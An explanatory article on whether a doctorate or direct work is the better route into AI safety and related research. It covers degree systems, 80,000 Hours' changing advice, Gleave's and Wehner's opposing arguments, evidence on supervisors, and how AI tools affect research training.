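# Graduate school and academic careers as routes to impact in AI safety, biosecurity and global priorities research

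## What a doctorate and an academic career involve

A doctorate, in most subjects a PhD, is the highest degree a university awards, and students earn it by producing original research over several years. It is the usual route into an academic career and a common one into research jobs elsewhere. People who choose their work mainly for the good it might do have long argued about whether a doctorate is worth the time.

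The argument mainly concerns three fields. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Biosecurity is the work of preventing dangerous outbreaks, natural or deliberate, and preparing for those that happen anyway. Global priorities research is the study, mainly in philosophy and economics, of which problems most deserve resources. Many of the people who debate the matter in public belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to help others most, but people outside it can face the same choice.

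### From master's degree to permanent post

After a bachelor's degree comes, in much of Europe, a master's of one or two years, and then the doctorate. Most people who want to stay in a university then take one or more postdocs, which are temporary research posts. The last step is a job that becomes permanent if the holder passes a review; Americans call this the tenure track. Jess Whittlestone, in 80,000 Hours' *Academic research* (2018), put the study and the postdocs together at 5 to 15 years, sometimes more. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit, started within effective altruism, that advises people on which careers do the most good.)

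| | United States | United Kingdom | Continental Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual entry | Bachelor's degree | Often a master's | Usually a master's |
| Length of PhD | 5–6 years | About 4 years | Commonly 3–5 years |
| Classes | About two years | Few or none | Few, varying by country |
| Usual funding | Free tuition and a stipend, often in return for teaching or work on a professor's grant | A studentship from a research council, university or charity | Often a salaried contract on a professor's project, or a scholarship |
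| Route to a permanent post | Assistant professorship, with a tenure review after about six years | Lectureship, permanent after probation | Varies widely; fixed-term posts are common and permanent ones can come late |

American doctorates take longer than British ones partly because they include a master's. Richard Batty noted in 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs* (2017) that programmes open to people without a master's often run one or two years longer than the others. Counted from the end of the bachelor's degree, an American doctorate takes five or six years, about the same as a British master's followed by a four-year doctorate.

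In the US, a doctoral student in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, spends the first year taking graduate courses, often teaching, and looking for an adviser, the professor who will supervise the research. In the second year, the student finishes courses and starts a first project, and most departments hold a qualifying exam around then. After that, students do research full time. They program, do mathematics, read papers and discuss ideas with collaborators, and they publish their work mostly as conference papers. Some spend a summer working at a company. Students spend the final year applying for jobs and writing the dissertation, which is often a collection of related papers.

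A PhD student in Britain starts research at once. They spend the first year reading and narrowing the topic, and it usually ends with a review in which the department decides whether the project can continue. They then spend two years on projects, write the thesis and take an oral examination. In either system, the later years of a PhD feel more like an entry-level research job with a single boss than like school.

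A student's freedom depends heavily on the adviser and on who pays. A student funded by a professor's grant works, more or less, on the research the grant was awarded for. A student with a personal fellowship, such as one from the US National Science Foundation, can join an adviser who has less money. Batty warned that famous advisers can be too busy to give feedback, and suggested that a junior professor with more time is sometimes the better choice.

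Postdoc positions last one to three years each. Postdocs usually work within a senior researcher's programme, with more say than students have. Companies hire many machine learning researchers straight from the doctorate, so this stage is easier to skip in that field than in biology. Faculty can choose their own research questions, but they also apply for grants and typically teach 10 to 12 hours a week in term, not counting preparation, marking and supervision. Whittlestone pointed out that graduate school gives people four to seven years to do almost nothing but learn to do research, which hardly any other job allows, so the doctorate may well contain the most research time despite offering the least formal independence. Many who start a PhD never finish it, and most who finish never get a permanent faculty job.

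Whittlestone thought that spending a year or two outside academia before a PhD does little harm to an academic career. Almost everyone in academia advises against taking a break after the doctorate, because postdocs and permanent posts go to the people with the strongest recent publications.

People take a master's degree to change subject, fill gaps in their mathematics, or find out whether they like research before committing years to it. For those who want a PhD, Batty favoured two-year master's degrees with a large research component. According to the accounts he collected, admission to machine learning programmes depends almost entirely on evidence that the applicant can do good research, and he advised students to delay graduating until they had completed a paper. He thought a master's was enough for most non-research technical jobs in industry.

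A law degree trains people for a profession and involves little original research. In the US it takes three years after the bachelor's, students commonly borrow to pay for it, and it leads to the bar exam. In Britain and much of Europe, law is a first degree. It is relevant here because employers ask for a law or policy degree for some government and policy posts, and a PhD in computer science does not substitute for one.

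### Terms people use to weigh the choice

*Career capital* means the skills, contacts, credentials, savings and reputation that let a person do more good later. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) also includes character. A student who leaves a PhD with two good papers, a letter from a respected professor and no debt has gained career capital even if nobody reads the thesis. The same article gives the main argument for building career capital early, which is that a few jobs do far more good than the rest and career capital is one of the main ways of getting into them.

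*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative given up, which for a doctorate is mostly years of other work and pay. In 2017 Batty put the median total pay of a machine learning engineer at $150,000. At that rate, a graduate who chose a five-year doctorate over the job gave up $750,000 before tax, minus the stipend, along with whatever they would have achieved in five years of engineering.

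*Counterfactual impact* is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took a PhD in genomics, moved into project management at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and went on to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Whittlestone judges that the centre would almost certainly not exist without him. Someone who takes a doctoral place that an equally good applicant would have filled, and writes much the same papers, makes little difference by doing so.

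*Personal fit* is how well a person would do in a path compared with others in it and with their own alternatives. Someone who can work happily for months on one narrow topic with little feedback fits a doctorate better than an equally clever person who needs weekly deadlines.

People in AI safety often distinguish two research roles. A *research lead* generates and selects research ideas, directs projects and decides how to respond to results. For example, a professor acts as a lead when she abandons a line of experiments because the early findings look like an artefact, and moves two students onto something new. A *research contributor* mainly carries out research that others direct, often as an engineer, such as a programmer who builds and debugs the training code for a colleague's experiment. In a small team, one person may do both. Much of the disagreement about PhDs is about which role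 a given person is aiming for, since few people think an engineer needs a doctorate to write good training code.

### Where AI safety researchers work

Some of the best-known AI safety teams are inside frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These teams train models to behave as intended, study what goes on inside them, and test them before release. Nonprofits do some of the same work from outside. METR measures what models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to use a model safely when its owners cannot trust it. Governments now employ researchers directly, most prominently at the UK's AI Security Institute and in smaller numbers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while the European AI Office works mainly on governance. Universities have a few dedicated groups, among them the Center for Human-Compatible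 AI at Berkeley and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, and many individual professors with a handful of students. Newcomers often enter the field through a fellowship programme, a paid and mentored research placement of a few months that does not require a doctorate. MATS is one of the best-known programmes.

The latest full estimate of the AI safety field's size, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The 2022 figure was about 400, of whom 300 were technical. Nobody disputes that the field is small beside the AI industry, and Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". The 2025 estimate is probably too low, however. It covers only organisations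 that are recognisably about AI safety, and it counts 15 technical people at OpenAI, whereas reports in 2026 put the company's safety staff at roughly 200 on a looser definition. A member of the Berkeley center reckoned that it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 counted. Some errors run the other way, because the count includes broad institutes whose staff mostly study other things. Publication data also suggest a larger field. Of 954 safety papers accepted at two leading machine learning conferences in 2026, only about 150 had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation, programme or funder, although a language model classified the papers and "safety" is loosely defined. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), by a contractor who mapped the field for MATS that spring, describes why counting is difficult. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, contractors appear on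 no staff list, and a programme for young researchers might devote 10 to 25 per cent of its effort to AI.

### How the advice on PhDs changed

Much of the public advice on these choices has come from 80,000 Hours. In 2017 Batty recommended machine learning as one of the best PhD subjects for people with a quantitative background who wanted to have a positive impact. His reasons were the technology's importance, the shortage of people able to do technical safety research, and the well-paid jobs available as a fallback. He also thought that research positions, in universities or companies, required the degree. He called the review a shallow investigation, and it rested largely on conversations with people who had done or were doing a machine learning PhD, who were likely to think well of the route. He did interview two people who had dropped out of their doctorates and quickly found good engineering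 jobs.

Jan Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind, took the PhD for granted on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2018. He advised studying computer science and mathematics, publishing a paper before applying, finding a supervisor with plenty of time, meeting future colleagues at conferences, and then getting hired. Later that year, 80,000 Hours published Whittlestone's *New career review on becoming an academic researcher* (2018). Much of it covers her figures on PhD completion and faculty jobs, which were discouraging, and she warned that people often stay in academia by default when they would do better elsewhere. She still thought academic research was one of the highest-impact paths for people who suit it.

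In November 2018, the 80,000 Hours podcast episode "PhD or programming?" discussed leaving a PhD for an engineering job. Daniel Ziegler had dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford that might have taken him six years, and got a job at OpenAI after about six weeks of preparation. Catherine Olsson had left a PhD in computational neuroscience and become a research engineer at Google Brain; she later moved to Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' introduction to the episode, Ziegler thought many others could do the same. Two successes cannot show how many would succeed, and Stanford had already selected Ziegler for research promise. His six weeks also prepared him for an engineering job, whereas a doctorate would have trained him for different work. Still, the two cases showed that a serious safety job no longer required the degree.

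By July 2023, the 80,000 Hours career review *AI safety technical research* described two routes. Strong software engineers could apply immediately for contributor roles in experimental work, even without a machine learning background. People able to get into a top-ten machine learning PhD programme had a path towards becoming research leads.

The dispute then moved to *AI timelines*, a person's probability distribution over when AI able to do most human knowledge work will arrive. If such AI is close, six years of training looks like a poor use of the remaining time. Alex Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, argued that the forecasts are too uncertain for their medians to carry much weight, and that finding the right path for oneself can easily matter more than matching it to a date. A commenter accepted these points but replied that they did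 not establish the title's claim, because people concerned with the problem could try to estimate how many of them should be doing PhDs, and that number might well shift with the forecast. Both can be right, since timelines may matter a good deal to how a whole group divides its efforts and still be a small part of one member's decision. 80,000 Hours sided with Lawsen in 2024, writing that whether to do a machine learning PhD "doesn't depend (much)" on timelines.

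80,000 Hours' newer advice still favours preparation, though not necessarily at a university. *How to get good at something useful* (2026) opens with Kate, who joined a nonprofit straight after her degree, stopped advancing, and returned to the corporate sector for several years. She thinks she would have done better to start there. 80,000 Hours has since narrowed its work to advanced AI and does little or no new research on other careers, so its material on biosecurity and global priorities research is getting old.

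Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, and others regard a doctorate as the best training for people who want to lead research. Some think capable people should instead learn by going straight into the work, through an engineering job or a fellowship. A third group holds that universities are the right place for some of the research, regardless of what the degree does for the student. These disagreements depend on how much time is left before very capable AI, how much employers and policymakers care about the credential, and what the student sacrifices during the years of study. In biosecurity and global priorities research, the time left before very capable AI often matters less and the credential often matters much more.

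## The case for a doctorate as training to lead research

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave argues that people in the field undervalue the degree. When he did his own PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, people in AI safety were surprised to hear it, and more surprised that he was enjoying it. He thinks people who hope to become research leads should do a doctorate by default, and that too many of them take engineering jobs or work alone instead. He does not recommend one for most people in the field.

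### What a research lead has to learn

Research leads need to know machine learning well and be at least competent at carrying out experiments or proofs. Gleave thinks the difficult part to learn is producing and judging ideas. People in the field call this judgement *research taste*, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has done the work. Suppose a colleague proposes six months of experiments to find out whether a model conceals what it knows. A researcher with good taste might notice within ten minutes that the test could not distinguish a model that conceals an answer from one that never learned it.

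Gleave counts leads among the field's main shortages, and the limited later evidence mostly supports this. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the fellowship programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said organisations lack senior people able to supervise newcomers, so they hire only those who can work with little guidance. Research taste was perhaps the most important skill they wanted and the hardest to develop. At the time, though, technical organisations were mainly trying to hire people who could run experiments quickly on an agenda someone else had set. Most of them expected that within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments, they would put more value on people who open up new lines of research. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of work published up to late April, the field probably does need more leaders, but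 many of the available sources are old or unreliable.

Gleave acknowledges that new research agendas may not be what the field most needs. If existing approaches are more or less sufficient, the most useful work is to build and scale them, which takes good engineers.

### How a doctorate teaches it

People learn research taste by trying many ideas and seeing which work, and Gleave doubts that anyone learns it by setting out to be an "ideas person". Testing one idea properly can easily take six months, so someone who learns only from finished projects gets about ten lessons in five years. An experienced mentor can often judge an idea on hearing it. A student who brings one idea a week gets a couple of hundred judgements over the same five years, hears the reasons for them, and abandons the dead ends early.

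Gleave advises students to try to predict what their adviser, other professors, postdocs and the better senior students will say, since each of them looks at a project differently. Students will eventually disagree with many of these people, including their adviser, and he takes that as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

An adviser's verdict is only a forecast. A student who hears two hundred of them learns to forecast the way the adviser does, mistakes included, and needs the ten finished projects to find out where the adviser goes wrong. So the method can't work much better than the adviser's judgement. Gleave accepts this, and thinks it matters enormously where people do the degree. He says students surrounded by mediocre researchers learn much less, and rates professors in the top departments as comparable to senior team leads at the best companies.

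A doctorate also gives students three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding and, under a hands-off adviser, the freedom to work on almost anything. Gleave thinks this is long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas that might fail. Advisers have a reason to help, because other academics judge them partly by their students' success. The pressure to publish teaches students to write for machine learning researchers with no prior interest in safety, which Gleave sees as a way to persuade the wider field that safety matters. He concedes that some people flounder without structure and that many use the freedom to write low-risk, incremental papers.

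His advice on how to spend a doctorate follows from his view of how research taste develops. He advises new students to work on other people's ideas, even ones unrelated to safety, under someone with time to give detailed feedback, often a junior professor, a postdoc or a senior student. They should also list their own ideas, good or bad, and write up the best as proposals of a page or two. They should then ask safety researchers whether the result would matter, and other machine learning researchers whether the project would work. After a year or two they should move on to their own projects, and later try to combine those into an agenda.

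### Whether a job teaches it as well

Gleave recommends that many people spend the first year or two of their careers as research contributors. People learn engineering faster and better in a company than in a university, and a student who starts a doctorate with those skills may be able to skip the stage of assisting a senior student. But he thinks contributors seldom learn to set a research agenda, because company leaders often set it and managers give engineers few chances to explore their own ideas. Many safety nonprofits also have a fixed agenda, and their staff are often too junior to mentor well.

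People who work independently can explore whatever they like, but they usually have no mentor. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that few qualified researchers have time to provide it. He makes a partial exception for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because quick experiments there help a lone researcher find out sooner when an idea is bad.

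Several of Gleave's readers thought he underrated companies. One offered to bet that industry would train many more alignment researchers than universities, and guessed that five years as a research engineer teach research at least as well as most PhDs do. Another reader, who knew Google and DeepMind through friends, doubted that the incentives there suited training researchers from scratch. A third had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing papers with little mentorship, and had spent a substantial amount of time there on their own research directions with a manager's guidance. This reader warned others not to generalise from such an unusual case. These accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest that some companies give engineers more freedom than Gleave supposed, and he had allowed that an engineering job at some firms would be better than a PhD.

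*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who started a doctorate in AI safety in Germany and quit, argues that people learn from quick feedback and that doctoral students get it slowly. Projects run for months or years, and a student may see the supervisor only once a week or have one who is not an expert in the topic. A company employee usually has more frequent check-ins and a team to learn from. Gleave considers weekly meetings fast because he compares them with working alone until a project succeeds or fails, while the former student considers them slow compared with working on a good team. Both comparisons are fair, and which one applies depends on the offers a person has. The two agree about research taste. The former student grants that doctoral students develop it by having ideas, watching them fail and having better ones, and that they wouldn't if a boss told them what to work on.

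Other readers pointed to the many researchers who volunteer as mentors for fellowship programmes such as MATS. One reader replied that this mentoring may be weekly but ends after a few months, whereas research taste probably takes years to develop.

### What the degree leaves out

Gleave's case for a PhD applies only to jobs leading research. He says the degree is not the best preparation for most roles in AI safety. In his view, someone who wants to be an excellent research engineer should join an excellent engineering team, and a PhD is of limited use in communications, project management or operations. He also thinks an engineering post at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a doctorate in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

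He also thinks doctoral students learn to predict whether a project will work, but learn very little about judging whether the result would matter for safety. A student might become very good at guessing which training method will raise a benchmark score without asking whether a higher score makes a dangerous system less likely. Universities reward publication, and papers can be publishable without being useful. Students whose colleagues care about safety learn to judge what matters by arguing with them. Gleave suggests reading groups in which one person explains and defends another researcher's agenda and the rest attack it, so that nobody present has their own work attacked. Other students have to get this practice at conferences, in shared offices in San Francisco or London, or through an internship with a safety team.

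A reader with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience thought the problem was more serious. The reader estimated that students spend less than 1 per cent of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes, and concluded that a doctorate outside AI safety wastes most of five years. This estimate does not necessarily refute Gleave's argument, because even an hour a week with an adviser comes to only about 250 hours in five years, or 2.5 per cent of normal working time. The two may roughly agree on how students spend their time but disagree about how much those few hours are worth. The reader's other objection, that most advisers are too stressed to train students properly, is harder to answer.

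The harshest critic in the thread wrote that many students learn bad methods of inference, a style of writing meant to sound clever, and a possessiveness about ideas that harms their field, and that some face incentives to commit fraud. The critic concluded that almost any other job would be better preparation for research for anyone who cannot find an honest and clear-headed adviser. Gleave agreed with much of this. He said that some groups do put publishing above everything and ignore fraud, and that applicants should read an adviser's papers closely and ask the adviser's students hard questions before accepting a place.

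Gleave rejected the conclusion, because students learn much that does not depend on an outstanding adviser. Reviewers and colleagues train them to compare a new method with a baseline, usually a simple existing method, to see whether it is an improvement. Students also learn to report error bars and to repeat a training run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance elements, in case a good result was luck. Gleave often finds these practices missing from the work of AI safety researchers who have neither done a PhD nor had an experienced mentor. In his experience, plenty of students with poor advisers turned out fine, helped by classes, lab mates, postdocs and peer review. He added that he could not say how they would have done otherwise, since their success might be largely due to the admissions process.

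### Training or selection

That last doubt applies to the most common evidence for the degree. According to *AI safety technical research*, the "vast majority" of research leads have PhDs, and Gleave has the same impression of the companies. Critics point to exceptions. According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, the heads of interpretability at both Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Neel Nanda, who was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team at 26, has only an undergraduate degree. He joked to 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that the most important thing he did was not to waste five years on a PhD. Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability research, has no undergraduate degree. According to 80,000 Hours, he left university, worked on machine learning by himself and eventually got an internship at Google Brain.

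Counting how many leads have PhDs cannot show whether the training made them leads. Suppose 100 equally able people enter the field, 85 of them with PhDs, and one in five becomes a lead with or without the degree. Then 17 of the 20 leads have PhDs, though the degree did not improve anyone's chances of becoming one. In reality the two groups are not equally able at the start. 80,000 Hours thinks an applicant to a top-20 machine learning programme probably needs a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, so these departments admit people who can already do some research. 80,000 Hours also writes that having a PhD, *or being the sort of person who could get one*, helps to show fit for safety research. And where an employer reserves senior posts for people with doctorates, its leads will have doctorates whether or not they learned anything from them.

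The exceptions are weak evidence too. Nanda credits his position mostly to luck. He entered interpretability when it was tiny and about to grow. He then joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later. It may also matter that both exceptions come from interpretability, the field where Gleave expected lacking a mentor to hurt people least. Nanda is not opposed to doctorates as such, and told his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that people should treat one as an environment for gaining skills and leave when something better comes along.

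A fair test would follow people admitted to the same programmes and compare those who enrolled with those who took a job instead. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety.

### Evidence on supervisors

Economists have done better on a related question, whether it matters who trains a doctoral student. A plain comparison misleads here too, because the best students go to the best departments and would have done well anywhere. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) avoids this problem by studying an event that changed departments for reasons unrelated to their students.

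In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3 per cent. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and the University of Berlin 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The dismissed mathematicians were younger than their colleagues and far more productive, having accounted for 47 per cent of the profession's publications, weighted by citations. Most of the vacancies stayed open for years, partly because the German states did not want to pay a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary at once.

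Waldinger collected data on 690 people who received mathematics doctorates from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He scored each department by the average citations to work its professors had published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, so a department's score changed only when people came or went. He then compared changes in students' results at departments that lost professors with changes over the same years at the others. This removes the effects of lasting differences between departments and of anything that affected the whole country. Some departments' scores rose because the professors they lost were weaker than their colleagues, so he could study both increases and decreases. The method assumes that without the dismissals, students' results would have followed the same trend in both groups of departments, and he ran several checks that supported this.

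The table gives his estimates of how students' prospects change when faculty quality rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differ.

| Outcome for the student | Average for all 690 | Effect of faculty one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
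| Had any citations in their lifetime | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, more than half the average in every row. They support Gleave's advice to care a great deal about where and with whom one studies. They are weaker evidence on whether to do a PhD at all, because everyone in the data did one. The students were also mathematicians working in a dictatorship in the 1930s, and some lost a supervisor halfway through a thesis, which may do more harm than having a weaker one from the start.

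In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used the same dismissals to show that the quality of a professor's local colleagues did not affect that professor's own output, though the quality of co-authors had a strong effect. His explanation is that young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their university and so depend on the people around them. If that is right, the years after a first degree are the time to be near excellent researchers. The finding does not imply that those researchers must be at a university, and a newcomer to a strong company team might gain as much if the senior people spend time teaching.

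The rest of the evidence is weaker. Earlier research on mentoring rested mainly on anecdotes and surveys, as *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) points out. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) uses one of the larger datasets now available to compare advisers at different career stages. Students of early-career advisers published more than students of mid- or late-career advisers, even after adjusting for the adviser's own publications. They also received more citations, and the advantage was larger among more successful students. On a measure adjusted for field and year, students of late-career advisers trailed by 0.078 at the 20th percentile and by 0.196 at the 80th, though the gap did not clearly widen in medicine, the natural sciences or the social sciences. The result fits Batty's advice to consider a junior professor, but students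 and advisers choose each other, and ambitious students may prefer younger advisers.

### AI tools and the apprenticeship

Gleave, like most writers on research training, says beginners learn by doing small pieces of someone else's project. AI systems can now do many of those pieces, so professors may no longer need students for them.

In *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research* (The Conversation, March 2026), a computer security academic described using AI for the kind of project he normally does with doctoral students, who write most of the proofs and programs. He worked out the mathematics in conversation with ChatGPT, used Claude Code to put the proofs into a form a computer could check, and had both write the demonstration programs. He estimated that six weeks of full-time effort produced what might have taken a student at least a year, and he thought he had learned as much as he would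 have with a student. But no student learned anything, and he argued that academics would be unwise to replace apprentices with AI.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, went further and supplied no scientific ideas. They gave groups of coding agents a topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that a full review would take them months, and they had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

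Gusev and Bernal Neira draw two consequences for training. First, a group with a fixed budget now does best, in theory, by paying one experienced person to set the direction and spending the rest on computing, since beginners produce the least per dollar. Second, the beginners who get in must start by choosing the direction, dividing the work and deciding which results to trust, which used to come at the end of a career. People used to learn that judgement over years of smaller tasks under someone who already had it, and agents now do the smaller tasks. They know of no tested way to give someone an experienced researcher's understanding without those years. They want universities and governments to pay for training deliberately, as a shared asset, because no single group has a reason to. Both work on theory-heavy subjects and take a strong view of how far automation has gone, but the budget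 argument requires only that agents be cheaper than students at students' tasks.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists research tasks such as reading papers, writing code, preparing samples, inspecting data and drafting manuscripts. Junior scientists acquire expertise through this seemingly routine work, and people need that expertise most when an AI system encounters something unusual or dangerous.

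PhD students are already handing over some of their writing to AI. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, examined nearly all American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics since 2019. They found no AI writing before 2023 but found it in 29 per cent of the dissertations filed in 2026. According to 李 (2026), in *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界*, a Chinese news report on the study, they ran the dissertation abstracts of more than 226,000 graduates through a commercial detector, and the rate in mathematics and computer science was 36 per cent. Within the same programme and year, graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Among those who had been undergraduates in the United States, the differences were 17 and 16 per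 cent respectively.

This does not show that AI made anyone a worse researcher, and the economists do not claim it does. Gross suggested that students who plan to leave academia may use AI more freely because nobody will judge them by the thesis. An abstract is also a small part of a dissertation, and some students may do the thinking themselves and then write it last, in a hurry.

Doctoral students seem to sense where the risk lies. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed a mid-2025 survey of 3,785 PhD students in the sciences and medicine, 53 per cent of whom already used AI daily or weekly. The largest group, 44 per cent, were fairly comfortable using it to follow and summarise the literature, but much less comfortable using it to write papers, analyse data or design experiments. Another 34 per cent disliked using it for anything. The respondents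 were volunteers, and their reservations may not have lasted, because AI tools have improved a great deal since.

Controlled experiments on learning with AI have had mixed results, and much of the difference seems to come from how people use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial in which Shen and Tamkin randomly gave some of 52 software developers an AI assistant while they learned a new programming library. Those with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it, and they had not finished the task significantly faster. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and those who had been able to ask an AI system for help did worse, and gave up more readily, on problems they then had to solve alone. But in Contractor and Reyes's supervised trial with 211 participants,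 access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in both this trial and the developers' trial, people who asked the assistant to explain things kept what they had learned, while people who had it do the work did not. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more diligent and learned more anyway. None of these experiments lasted nearly as long as a five-year doctorate, and it is unknown whether a quiz on a programming library predicts research taste.

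Some researchers expect AI agents to improve doctoral training. Particle physics students now spend so much time on software that writing code is nearly synonymous with graduate work, according to *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026). If agents write the code, students could spend that time developing physical intuition and learning to ask good questions and judge when to trust a result. This sounds plausible where the routine work was a distraction, but less so where people acquire judgement by doing it. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) gives an example from social science. Students can see when an agent misapplies a difficult statistical method if they have worked through it by hand, but not if they have only run the software package. The paper also recommends more training in theory, arguing that AI is weakest there. That argument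 is less convincing now that AI systems have proved major results in mathematics this year, but the example doesn't depend on it.

*In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) predicts that policymakers, companies and the public will prize trustworthy people who can keep up with AI systems and direct them. The MATS interviews lend this some support. Hiring managers reported that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept poor code without noticing. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years while taste and judgement became more valuable. However, demand for people with judgement can rise even as the ways of acquiring it get worse.

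AI probably does weaken the doctorate as an apprenticeship, at least where advisers let agents take over the small tasks. But students still have the weekly argument with an adviser, which is the part Gleave relies on most. AI may weaken the alternatives more, because a company that no longer needs junior engineers has little reason to hire and train them, whereas universities and research councils still pay for training as such. Any estimate of how long human research taste will stay ahead of AI's depends on forecasts of AI progress.

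Much of the training is left to the student. Nanda uses language models heavily and thinks newcomers who ignore them are making a mistake, but tells people who want to learn from a piece of programming to write it themselves and use the model only as a tutor. Applicants to a research group could ask its current students which tasks they still do by hand, and whether anyone goes over the results with them.

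## The case for going straight into AI safety work

Jan Wehner, a former doctoral student who thinks PhD students get feedback too slowly, published *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* in December 2025. During his PhD, he worked on the safety and inner workings of language models at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. According to *Jan Wehner*, his staff page at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), he later took a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then joined IAPS, a think tank. He therefore recommends roughly the route he took. But he left the doctorate with papers at major conferences, which presumably helped him get the fellowship, so his career doesn't show that he could have skipped the PhD. He warns readers that some of his advice is second-hand and that he is less confident of it outside Germany.

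Wehner argues that employers in machine learning and AI safety judge people on the work they can show. A doctorate is a good time to produce that work, but people can also do so in an engineering job, an internship or a fellowship. Anthropic says its fellowship requires no PhD, published papers or earlier machine learning experience, and OpenAI says its fellowship gives priority to research ability, technical judgement and execution. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a fellow describes getting into the autumn 2026 round of MATS with no machine learning on their CV.

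That fellow was probably unusual. According to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference, or the equivalent. The estimate is anecdotal, but if it and 80,000 Hours' description of the bar for top-20 doctoral programmes are both right, the typical fellow has a stronger record than a student who only just gets into one of those programmes. Employers may not care about the doctorate itself, but they do care about the kind of work that many people first produce during one.

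Wehner also argues that people inside a company or safety organisation learn which problems are urgent. They hear about safety failures as they happen and learn what evidence would convince decision-makers. He says academics tend to invent a problem in isolation, convince themselves that it matters and spend years on it. For example, a student might spend two years on a defence against a kind of attack that companies had already stopped worrying about, and find this out only when the paper was published.

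He grants that this way of working sometimes produces breakthroughs and that it suits fundamental research. A company's urgent problems also mostly concern its current models, so someone who worries mainly about much more capable systems might do better to ignore those problems. Fellowships give outsiders some of the same information, since Anthropic's fellows choose from projects its researchers propose.

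Wehner thinks teams generally teach faster than supervisors, but that having a great mentor matters more than either. Gleave holds a similar view, and the two mostly disagree about where a newcomer is likely to find such a mentor.

Wehner's last main argument is that many people do a doctorate by default. Universities make it look like the natural next step for clever students, and some continue because they enjoyed a master's thesis. He calls that weak evidence, because a doctorate lasts much longer (three to seven years) and often comes with a different topic and supervisor. He advises people to try a job, an internship or a fellowship before deciding. Alex Lawsen, in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, likewise wrote that doing a PhD before checking whether one can go straight into the work looks like a mistake. Even the reader who objected most strongly to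 Wehner's conclusion recommended working in a normal job first, to tell a real interest in research from a reluctance to leave university.

### Research engineering

Research engineers build and run the software that trains and tests models. Research engineering has been the best-known route that avoids a doctorate since November 2018, when 80,000 Hours published its interview with Olsson and Ziegler and a guide to the field by Olsson. The job has a salary and no end date, and a manager and colleagues provide the mentoring. In early 2026, Anthropic asked for a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience for its full-time posts. Wehner suggests starting as an engineer and moving gradually into research.

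It is hard to say how often people manage that move, because companies rarely publish how many people apply for engineering posts or how many of their engineers end up leading research. Gleave thinks few people manage it, and the reader who got considerable freedom at OpenAI thought their own case unusual. The work is also changing. If demand for junior technical staff falls, as the hiring managers in the MATS interviews expected, engineers who start now may need to make research decisions sooner than Olsson and Ziegler did.

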